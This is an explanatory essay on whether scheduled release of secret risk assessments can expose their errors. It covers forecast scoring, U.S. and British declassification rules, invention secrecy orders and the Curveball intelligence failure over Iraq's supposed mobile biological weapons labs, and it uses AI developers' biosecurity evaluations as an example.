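# Scheduled disclosure and sunset clauses as checks on secret risk assessments

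## How could later release reveal errors in a secret assessment?

Scheduled disclosure is a rule, set in advance, that makes a secret document public on a stated date or after a stated event. A sunset clause is similar: secrecy lapses unless an official justifies renewing it. Both mostly apply to old government papers, but they could also cover risk assessments that an organization withholds because publishing them could help someone do harm. For example, an intelligence agency might conclude that a foreign laboratory is making a biological weapon, or a company might test whether its newest AI model would help an amateur work with a pathogen. Either may publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence, or withhold both. The time between writing and release is the embargo.

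Withholding a risk assessment keeps the public uninformed and also makes errors harder to find. When a researcher publishes an assessment, outsiders check the arithmetic, rerun the experiment and question the sample. Only insiders can check a withheld one, and they are few, often share the assessor's training and employer, and may already have acted on the judgement. Even a partly published assessment can lack the details critics need. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that developers' reports frequently omit basic details of method. For details too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement. This adds one reader, perhaps a very good one, while later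 release would let everyone else check the assessment too, though only years after the decision.

### The chain of conditions

A later release can expose an error only if five conditions are met. The assessment must contain a claim definite enough to be wrong. The original must survive unaltered, and its holder must actually release it. Someone must have established the facts, which forecasters call the ground truth. Finally, a critic must be able to compare the claim with those facts and score it.

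Suppose a developer's biosecurity team writes in a secret memo that there is a 90% chance that "this model provides substantial uplift to novices". Uplift is how much access to the model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. An annex defines "substantial" to mean that, in a laboratory trial on a harmless stand-in procedure, novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps as novices with web search alone. The company promises to release the memo in three years. In the second year, a university runs the trial and finds no difference between the two groups. Once the memo is released, a critic can compare it with the trial result and see that the team was confident in a claim the trial contradicted.

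If the team had written that the model "may" provide uplift, the trial would not contradict the claim, and the critic could not show an error. Leaving "substantial" undefined would make the claim nearly as hard to refute, as two real studies show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer and found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

 

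*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory instead. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and one hypothesis in the paper is that benchmarks overestimate how useful the models are to untrained people. A team that had predicted nothing more specific than "substantial uplift" could cite the computer tasks, while its critics could cite the laboratory results. McCaslin and colleagues ask that a developer's report state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. A memo that named those results before the trial would leave much less room for this dispute.

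The original assessment can be lost without any fraud. If staff revise a working document and the file server keeps only the latest version, an estimate of 90% may have become 60% by the day of release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, mentions one remedy, called a cryptographic commitment. The assessor publishes a value computed from the secret document, and readers later use that value to check that the released document matches the original.

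A scheduled release may also never happen, because another firm has bought the company or the lawyers have found a reason to wait, or the memo may appear with the number blacked out. A subtler failure is selective release, where a team wrote nine memos and the company publishes only the three that turned out well. *Evaluation Cards* lists this "file-drawer" risk among the things a developer should address. Developers already disclose little about their risk evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, found that 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release, and that only IBM published a risk evaluation outsiders could reproduce. Governments miss their own deadlines too. The Moynihan Commission, a statutory body that studied American government secrecy, reported in its *Summary of Findings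 and Recommendations* (1997) that over 1.5 billion pages of records more than 25 years old were still classified, some of them rightly.

There may never be real results to check the assessment against, because laboratory trials are slow and nobody has to run one. The company might also respond to the memo by removing the dangerous ability before launch. The university would then be testing a different model from the one the team assessed, so its results might not show whether the warning was right.

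Lastly, a critic who has the memo and the trial can score the memo's 90% forecast against the trial's "no", but may still be unable to find out why the team was wrong. That requires the team's test questions, its methods and preferably the model itself, which the company may have retired.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a company with an embarrassing memo has a motive both to edit it and to delay its release.

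### What ends an embargo

A release trigger is the date or event that ends the embargo, and there are four main kinds. One is a fixed date, such as 25 years after writing. Outsiders can tell at once when the holder has missed it, but whoever picks the date has to guess how long the hazard will last and when the truth will be known.

An event trigger ties release to the reason for secrecy. For example, the memo is released when a vaccine or other countermeasure becomes available, or when the trial's results are reported. The event may never occur, and if it does, somebody, usually the holder of the secret, has to declare that it has occurred.

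Under a sunset with renewal, secrecy ends unless officials act to extend it. Its appeal over ordinary classification is that information doesn't stay secret just because officials do nothing. The Moynihan Commission proposed that classification last no more than ten years unless the agency recertified the particular information based on current risks, and that everything be released at 30 years unless the agency showed demonstrable harm. Such a clause changes little, though, if renewal takes only a signature.

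Under a supersession rule for AI, the developer releases its evaluations of a model once a more capable one replaces it. Because models are replaced quickly, the assessors would probably still be in their jobs when critics responded to their work. However, the developer decides what counts as a replacement, and replacing a model does not make hazardous details in its evaluation safe to release.

### Scoring the claim

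The usual yardstick comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". In its common modern form it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability, $o_i$ is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on the opposite outcome, so for yes-or-no questions it gives exactly double.)

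The team said 90% and the trial found no uplift, so its score is $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$. A more cautious assessor who said 60% scores 0.36.

| Stated probability of uplift | Score if the trial finds none | Score if the trial finds uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Assessors get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an assessor believes the probability is $p$ but writes $f$, the expected score is $p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2$, which equals $p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$. The second term is positive unless $f=p$, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

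One case cannot show that the 60% assessor has better judgement. Suppose that 85% of models with the same test results provide substantial uplift, and this one belonged to the other 15%. Over many such models, the 90% assessor would average 0.13, better than the 60% assessor's 0.19, despite scoring worse on this one. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives a military example. If a general claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, nobody can tell whether the judgement was flawed or the general was unlucky.

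The solution is to check the calibration of many judgements together, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Friedman did this with surveys of nearly 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% probability were true 57% of the time. Suppose one team's 90% claims come true 90% of the time, and another team is as overconfident as those officials. A single miss is about four times as likely from the overconfident team, so it is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Over ten independent claims, the well-calibrated team would miss four or more about 1% of the time, and the overconfident team about 69% of the time. A developer that writes four such memos a year would struggle to supply ten claims, and they will not be independent if they all rely on the same flawed test.

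Calibration alone is not enough either. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point to the meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every tenth day, and who is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. They also warn against comparing scores across questions of different difficulty. The best possible forecaster of coin flips averages 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace averages about 0.07. (They print 0.077, but one thirteenth times twelve thirteenths is 0.071.)

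Scoring an assessment requires a number, or a word that a scorer can convert into one. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "likely" is good enough, because American intelligence estimates have printed a seven-step scale of such words and a scorer can assign each step its midpoint. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), lists "may" and "could" as synonyms of "possible", which he reserved for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the writer cannot state, so neither outcome can count against a sentence that uses them.

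In March 1951, an American National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who would chair the board that oversaw the drafting of these estimates from 1952, asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast's squared error could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on whose odds are used. The CIA marked Kent's essay about this Confidential and approved its release in 1993.

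Kent defended calling an event merely "possible" when the evidence supports no odds at all, because this can still prompt readers to make contingency plans. That seems right, and some warnings about biological risk will take this form. Critics can later examine the reasoning behind such warnings but cannot score their accuracy.

### Learning and discipline

Advocates of release tend to claim two benefits together, learning and discipline, which depend on different conditions. Learning means that people study the opened record, find out which kinds of judgement went wrong, and assess better next time. It requires every step in the chain to work, though it can happen long after the original assessor has died. Discipline means that assessors take more care now because they expect someone to read their work later, so it depends only on the expectation of release. An unforeseen leak can therefore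 support learning even though it disciplined no one. If the holder of the record makes a believable promise to release it and later breaks that promise, the assessors may have been more careful, but there is still nothing to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that officials can learn from past errors. Friedman gave a random group of officials a two-minute reading on how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen it. The feedback concerned other people's mistakes, as would an archive of opened assessments. But these were quick survey answers, and even the group with feedback did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

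It is harder to predict whether the expectation of release would discipline analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser expect that measuring accuracy would help analysts who dissent and turn out to be right, whereas the existing system tends to reward volume and pleasing superiors. But Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe agencies that are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats, and people in that position have reason to play safe. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, they call accountability "no panacea". Analysts can most easily protect themselves from future critics by writing "may", so if they expect release, they could avoid the definite claims that release was supposed to test.

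A long embargo can also delay criticism until it no longer affects the analyst's chances of promotion. Under a 25-year rule, an analyst who writes an assessment at fifty will be seventy-five when critics get the file.

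## How do automatic declassification and other release deadlines work, and are they kept?

In the United States, a government assessment normally gets a release date on the day an official classifies it. The rules are in *Executive Order* 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) mentions work with National Security Council staff on improving the system, but agencies were still following the 2009 order a year later. On August 3, 2026, ISOO (2026) published the current list of exemptions, with the same 25-, 50- and 75-year limits as the order Obama signed.

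### From classification to release

The official who classifies a document must set a date or event for its release, based on how long the contents will stay sensitive. An official who can't name an earlier date sets it at ten years, or up to 25 if the material seems to need it. Only the identities of human sources and "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from these limits at the outset. Intelligence assessments mostly draw on other secret documents and must carry the longest duration set for any of them, so a single agent's report marked for 25 years keeps the whole assessment secret for 25 years.

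The White House order also bars officials from classifying anything to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. That seems to cover a mistaken risk assessment, but the people who could spot a violation are mostly insiders with clearances. The order encourages them to file a challenge.

Under automatic declassification, a record loses its classified status on December 31 of the 25th year after its creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. This applies only to records that archivists have judged permanently valuable. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013), James David, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum who has followed the program for years, puts these at about 8% of all classified records. A finished intelligence estimate would presumably qualify, but the drafts, test data and dissenting emails behind it might not.

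An agency head can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule if its release should "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to cause one of nine kinds of harm. These include exposing intelligence sources and methods, weakening American codes, and seriously harming relations with a foreign government. The second of the nine, which matters most for biological assessments, covers information that would assist in "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction". On a plain reading, that includes a production method but not a statement of the odds that some country has a weapon.

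The agency must request this exemption from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials, at least a year before the deadline. It must describe the information, explain why it needs longer protection, and propose a new date or an event that people outside the agency can verify. The panel may refuse or choose an earlier date. The agency head may then appeal to the President, and the information stays secret during the appeal. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, the records become declassified if the panel does not approve the exemption.

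In practice the panel mostly approves guides that list categories of information, and agency reviewers then apply them to millions of pages. The National Archives tells agencies to review and update their guides at least every five years. In the list ISOO published in August 2026, eleven of the approved guides date from 2018, including those of the CIA, the Navy and the State Department. The agencies may have reviewed these guides and found nothing to change.

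Records exempted at 25 years open at 50, except for information about human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The weapons exception is narrower than the one at 25 years, since plenty of information could "assist" a weapon builder without being a key design concept. In extraordinary cases, agencies can also propose to keep other specific information past 50 years. Whatever remains opens at 75 years unless the panel approves a further exemption. Twenty of the 32 agencies and components on ISOO's list hold the weapons exemption at 25 years, but only the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense hold it at 75.

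Consider a National Intelligence Estimate from October 2002, the month in which American agencies completed their estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. (Officials released parts of that one early, for reasons that had nothing to do with the schedule.)

| Date | What happens under the order |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Last day for an agency to propose a new exemption from the 25-year rule |
| December 31, 2027 | The estimate opens, except for exempted information |
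| December 31, 2052 | Exempted information opens, except for human sources, key weapon design concepts and extraordinary cases |
| December 31, 2077 | The rest opens, unless the panel has approved a further exemption |

The 2027 date can also slip without any exemption. The eCFR's *Automatic declassification* rule, which implements the order, lets agencies treat related records spanning up to ten years as one block and count the 25 years from the newest record. If the October 2002 estimate were the oldest record in a block that ran to 2012, it would be declassified at the end of 2037. Agencies can also get five more years for records on obsolete or damaged media, and three more for records they forgot they had.

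A joint estimate contains information from several agencies, and each may want to review its own part. The archives have to refer the document to those agencies, and an agency that fails to answer within one to three years loses its claim. But that period starts only when the archives send the referral. Since June 2026, the State Department has let other agencies release most of its information dated 2006 or earlier without asking it first (ISOO 2026).

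Agencies can also exempt a document from the day it is written. In a September notice, ISOO (2025) explained that an agency may copy an approved exemption into the guide its staff use to classify new documents. A new document can then carry a 50-year date from the start, and no one has to ask at year 24 whether it still needs protection. The agency must tell the panel of this plan beforehand and get its approval, except for the two standing 50-year exceptions, which need no panel approval. An agency can therefore keep a biological assessment classified past 50 years on its own judgement that the assessment contains a key design concept.

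### Nuclear secrets

None of these dates apply to Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and their use in generating energy. Congress made this information secret in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. The dates also don't apply to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the United States stored them. Under federal regulations, a document marked as containing either kind has no automatic release date until the Department of Energy removes the marking.

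Biological weapons have no equivalent statute, so assessments of them fall under the ordinary schedule. But if a report covers both nuclear and biological weapons, one secret paragraph on warhead design would prevent the biological chapters from being declassified automatically. Under a special rule, intelligence about some foreign nuclear programs stays secret by default until the government declassifies comparable facts about its own program.

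The nuclear exclusion has also slowed the release of other papers. In the 1990s, reviewers accidentally released some nuclear information in files they were declassifying, and Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl-Lott amendment. It requires specially trained staff to read a series of files page by page unless an agency certifies that the series is "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. David found that agencies had apparently certified very few series.

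### The record of missed deadlines

President Clinton created automatic declassification by an order in April 1995. It required all permanently valuable secret records from before 1975 to open in April 2000, whether or not they had been reviewed. David describes how presidents repeatedly postponed that deadline. Many agencies took years to set up a program, and almost none released old, low-level papers in bulk, although the order's drafters had expected them to. In 1999 Clinton moved the deadline to October 2001 for records involving one agency and to April 2003 for those involving several. In 2003 President Bush moved it to the end of 2006 and added four new grounds for delay. These could be combined, so a roll of Army microfilm from 1962 that also concerned the State Department would not be due for release until the end of 2014. President Obama's order dropped the deadline for records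 awaiting review by a second agency and replaced it with the referral clock.

According to David, three presidents in a row changed the deadlines. Postponement was the obvious response each time, because otherwise hundreds of millions of unread pages would have become public overnight. A rule that opens records "whether or not" anyone has read them pressures slow agencies only if the president is willing to enforce it.

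Agencies also took whole series of files out of the program. In 1998 the White House exempted 94.5 million pages at the CIA, 60% of the agency's eligible records. The FBI had obtained a permanent exemption for all its files in a little-publicized 1995 agreement. By 2006 it had stopped relying on that exemption, partly because a preliminary review of the files showed that a blanket exemption was unnecessary. That suggests some of the other exemptions might also have proved unnecessary if reviewed. David could not check this, because when he asked eight agencies for their lists of exempted series, the CIA refused to release any of its list, and the Army and the Defense Secretary's office never replied.

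ISOO reported that about 1.3 billion pages were declassified from 1995 through 2011, perhaps half of those eligible. David doubts the figure because several agencies may have counted the same document, and the rates varied enormously.

| Agency (years) | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department (1995–2011) | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| Navy (1995–2011) | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
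| CIA (1995–2011) | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| National Reconnaissance Office (1995–2006) | 1.5 million | 71,000 | 5% |

The low rates are for intelligence agencies, whose papers a critic of secret threat assessments would most want. The National Security Agency is an exception, at 38 million of 48 million pages. Obama's order created the National Declassification Center to clear a backlog of 361 million pages at the National Archives. By the end of 2012, the center had finished with 94 million pages and opened 57 million, almost all of them older, lower-level documents. The backlog included 4.5 million pages with the special markings that protect intelligence sources and methods, and the center could not declassify any of them.

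David blames part of this on "pass-fail" review, in which the reviewer withholds a whole document if one word in it still deserves protection. The eCFR rule encourages agencies to black out the sensitive words and release the rest, but does not require it, and David found that only the CIA did so. An assessment's probability could in principle be released without its hazardous technical annex, but under pass-fail review the annex keeps the probability secret, so critics cannot score it. Critics may therefore have more to score from the CIA than its rate in the table suggests, because a redacted document can still contain a judgement that they can score.

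Records can also remain unavailable after they are declassified. Agencies usually keep their records for decades before sending them to the National Archives. The CIA's schedule allows fifty years, though the agency puts some declassified papers in a public database sooner. The archivists have no power to make an agency hurry. In 2007, staff at the Reagan Library said they would need a hundred years to process its records with the resources they had. Officials have even withdrawn a few reports on biological weapons that they had already declassified.

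David thought the amount of secret paper would have kept growing without the program, and he expected the new center to release many more high-level files. His figures stop in 2012, so they can't show whether it did.

Anyone who does not want to wait for scheduled declassification can ask an agency to review a particular document. Under the procedures set out by ISOO (2026), the agency has a year to decide and 180 days to answer an appeal. If it misses either deadline, the requester can go to the same interagency panel that approves exemptions. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel can now send such cases back, and an agency that missed the one-year deadline then gets another year.

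ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page shows how long appeals can take. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents, the newest from 1975, in response to an appeal with a 2008 case number. This year it also kept a 1963 telegram classified to protect human intelligence. The panel publishes its rulings, and agencies must follow them in later cases, so one decision about an old biological assessment could open others like it.

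### Three other designs

Britain's deadline is shorter, at 20 years, though still much longer than the roughly five-year lag on the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts. The Public Records Act of 1958 closed government files for 50 years. Parliament cut this to 30 in 1967 and to 20 in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act of 2010. During the transition, which began in 2013, departments handed over two years' worth of files each year. At 20 years, a department must transfer the records it has selected for preservation to the National Archives or get a minister's approval to keep them. An advisory council that includes historians and archivists examines these requests. Historians now get Cabinet minutes and prime ministers' files a decade sooner, but the intelligence services have standing permission to retain their records, and transferred files can stay closed under exemptions in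 the Freedom of Information Act.

The rule also depends on departments disclosing which records they hold. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans whom the colonial government had detained in the 1950s, the Foreign Office acknowledged that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. By law it should have transferred them, or obtained permission to keep them, long before. Because no public catalogue listed the files, outsiders could not complain about the missed deadline. An unlisted risk assessment would pose the same problem.

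American patent law has a true sunset clause. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defense agency considers its publication dangerous. In peacetime the order lapses after a year unless the agency decides that the national interest still requires it. Yet very few orders end, according to Patent Office figures obtained by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. At the start of fiscal year 2010, 5,081 orders were in force. That year the office rescinded 32 of them, about 0.6%, and issued 86 more, leaving 5,135. By 2022 the total had passed 6,000.

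An agency that renews more than 99% of its orders is probably not reconsidering each one from scratch, though nearly all of these inventions may still have been dangerous. The agency also faces no penalty for renewing an order needlessly. When an order ends, the inventor can publish and the Patent Office can grant the patent, sometimes decades after the application. In 2000, it granted a patent on a cipher machine for an application filed in 1933. The public learns little about the orders still in force beyond how many there are.

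Congress can also order the release of information on a specific subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) cites a 2022 law that directed the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 11 attacks. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 set a much firmer deadline, giving the Director 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. The act required details about institute researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019, including their names, symptoms and jobs. The Director could redact only what was needed to protect sources and methods. The House passed the bill by 419 votes to none, and President Biden signed it on March 20.

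The 90-day deadline fell on June 18, and the Director's office published its report on June 23, a short delay by the standards of declassification. The report, about ten pages long, disclosed that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favored natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory accident, and the CIA and one other agency had reached no conclusion. It also confirmed that several researchers at the institute had been ill that autumn with symptoms consistent with COVID-19 but also with other diseases. It did not name the researchers or include the underlying intelligence reports. Josh Hawley and Mike Braun, the senators who had sponsored the bill, complained that the report fell well short of what the law required.

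The short deadline got the agencies' conclusions released while people still cared about them, but much less of the evidence came out. No one can score those conclusions yet, because the agencies gave levels of confidence instead of probabilities and nobody has established how the pandemic began. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it now considered a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. The 2023 report at least lets outsiders see that the CIA changed its position.

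## Why was the assessment of Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories wrong, and how was the error found?

Unlike their conclusions about the origin of COVID-19, American intelligence agencies' conclusions about Iraq can already be checked for accuracy. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and added that it had mobile plants for producing biological agents. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, search teams found neither the weapons nor the plants. The estimate's 25-year release date is the end of 2027, but the public knew most of the story by 2006.

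The fullest account is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by a commission that President Bush appointed in February 2004. Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the commission. Its members and staff read internal emails and cables and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials.

### Curveball

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany was telling that country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq made biological agents in trailers. American officials came to know him by the code name Curveball. By his account, Iraq had turned to mobile plants in 1995 to evade United Nations inspectors, and one unit had started production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. (The commission left Germany's name out of its published report,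 but journalists supplied it.)

The BND questioned Curveball but would not let American officers meet him, saying that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. It passed his statements to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other American agencies almost 100 reports from him.

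An agency that circulates a source's claims is supposed to try to find out whether he really had access to what he describes, why he is talking, and whether a hostile government controls him. Defense HUMINT didn't try. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit", and that if analysts found the reports credible, then the source was valid. But analysts can only judge whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and within the source's claimed access, and a dishonest engineer could probably invent a story that passes all three tests. The BND's refusal to let Defense HUMINT meet the source wasn't much of an excuse either, because CIA officers routinely look into sources they cannot meet.

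Analysts believed that three other people had confirmed Curveball's story, though each had supplied only one report. One, an asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable production facilities, but directly contradicted himself in October 2003. Another described production units on trucks and railway cars, though the public version of the commission's report says little else about his account.

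The worst case involved a source whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice warning of this, but it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and work out which report it concerned. By July they were using his information again, and it went into the October estimate.

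The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". A rough calculation shows how much that phrase could mislead. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the plants exist, and a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by $3^4=81$ and raise the probability to about 99%, while one report would raise it to 75%. Curveball's other 99 reports add very little to his first, because if he invented the plants, he could also have invented the details.

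The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies had "deemed credible". Apparently this meant only that his story was technically plausible. The estimate did not mention that no American agency had been able to question him. With that information, policymakers might still have believed him, as the commission conceded, but they would have known the risk they were taking.

### From "could have" to "has"

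In the late 1990s, American analysts wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. The commission traced how their wording hardened.

| Date | What analysts or officials concluded |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Iraq is hiding parts of its program, and will probably wait for sanctions to end or inspections to weaken before it makes agents again |
| 1999 | Iraq is "revitalizing" the program and "probably continuing work to develop and produce" agents |
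| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units (George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, to senators) |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

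The December 2000 wording was about right for the evidence. Over the next 22 months, the analysts received little new evidence about the mobile plants beyond more reports from Curveball and one report from each of the other informants. During that time, they dropped the words "single source" and the admission that they could not confirm the claim.

American analysts overestimated Iraq's biological weapons program partly because their last big mistake had been to underestimate it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq began to admit that it had made more than 30,000 liters, some of it already loaded into bombs and missile warheads. This was the kind of feedback that advocates of later release hope for, on the same country and the same kind of weapon, but a single case mainly taught the analysts to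 make higher estimates.

Analysts had also learned that Iraq was good at hiding things, and they came to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In one memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the United Nations inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden". By this reasoning, no search could ever show that there was nothing to find. The commission accepted that suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it blamed the analysts for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was.

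Because the assessment said that Iraq "has" mobile laboratories, critics can judge whether it was right, which they could not have done if it had said "could have". But the vaguer wording would have given policymakers a more accurate picture of what the agencies knew.

### Warnings before the invasion

Several people inside the intelligence agencies saw reasons to doubt Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him once, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. But Curveball spoke excellent English, contrary to what the BND had said, and he seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001, the BND was reporting that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.

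Later that year, two foreign services noticed that Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site, but aerial or satellite images showed a wall across their path. Analysts "set that information aside" and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. This was probably the most useful of the early warnings, because it concerned a physical fact that someone could check. The others mostly concerned Curveball's drinking and temperament, which did not rule out that he was telling the truth.

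In April 2002, a foreign service that also received Curveball's reports told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of people "we would normally assess as fabricators". But the service was inclined to believe much of what he said and continued to support his reports officially. CIA analysts saw these warnings but still trusted him, mainly because his descriptions were so detailed. Analysts at other agencies did not see the CIA's messages about the BND's trouble with him.

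Around the time of the October estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

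On December 19, the division's group chief, the officer responsible for that part of Europe, argued about Curveball's reliability with an analyst from WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. The group chief pointed out that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that his reports had improved markedly over time but dwindled once he had the German equivalent of a green card. She thought he could have taken some of his knowledge from published material. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported it. The assistant, who regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, wrote a memorandum the next day that began with five reasons for believing Curveball. Further down, he mentioned that legitimate questions remained and that the BND might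 be lowering its opinion of Curveball.

The CIA's station in Germany sent another warning on January 27, 2003. The station wrote that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's reports and that "the source himself is problematical". Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, was preparing a speech on Iraq's weapons for the United Nations Security Council, and the division chief says he twice tried to stop it from relying on Curveball. He recalls telling McLaughlin that Curveball could be a fabricator, and telling Tenet by telephone, the night before the speech, that the reporting had problems. McLaughlin does not remember the conversation, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form. It also noticed that criticism of Curveball grew "less pointed" when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

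Powell and his staff spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. The commission found no evidence that any CIA leader told them about the doubts, and nobody told Powell that the Iraqi National Congress's source was a known fabricator. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings on the speech, but did not realize that the passage came from the man named in the notice. On February 5, Powell described to the Security Council the mobile plants and the accident that had supposedly killed 12 people.

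### The trailers

In April 2003, Kurdish forces seized a trailer carrying industrial equipment near Mosul, and in May American troops found a similar one in the city. On May 7, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone, said American and British experts had concluded that the first trailer did not appear to have any use except making biological weapons (Rhem, 2003, *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility*).

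On May 28 the CIA and DIA published a short paper, *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003). They called the trailers "the strongest evidence to date" that Iraq had been hiding a biological warfare program, and said they were "confident" that the April trailer was a mobile plant. An intelligence official told Broad (2003), a *New York Times* reporter, that the agencies were confident mainly because the trailers resembled what Iraqi sources had described.

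The agencies had an explanation for each piece of evidence against their assessment. Preliminary tests found no trace of five standard biological agents, but the agencies said they had expected this because they suspected the Iraqis had decontaminated the trailer. Where the trailers differed from Curveball's description, the agencies thought the designers had probably improved them. The trailers could not have carried out every step of production alone, so the agencies supposed that companion vehicles were still missing. Iraqi officials at the site where troops found the May trailer looked at photographs and said the equipment made hydrogen for artillery weather balloons. The agencies considered this a plausible cover story, but thought some test results and the size of the equipment counted against it. A few outside experts had suggested other uses in the press, and the agencies dismissed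 them as "not on the scene".

Some of these answers were reasonable on their own, but together they meant that almost no result would have changed the agencies' minds. The argument was also partly circular. Curveball recognized a trailer in photographs, which helped persuade the agencies that it was a weapons plant, and they then cited the trailers as proof of the program he had described. They still counted three other sources as corroboration. One of them, a defector from Iraqi intelligence, appears to be the man Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator a year earlier.

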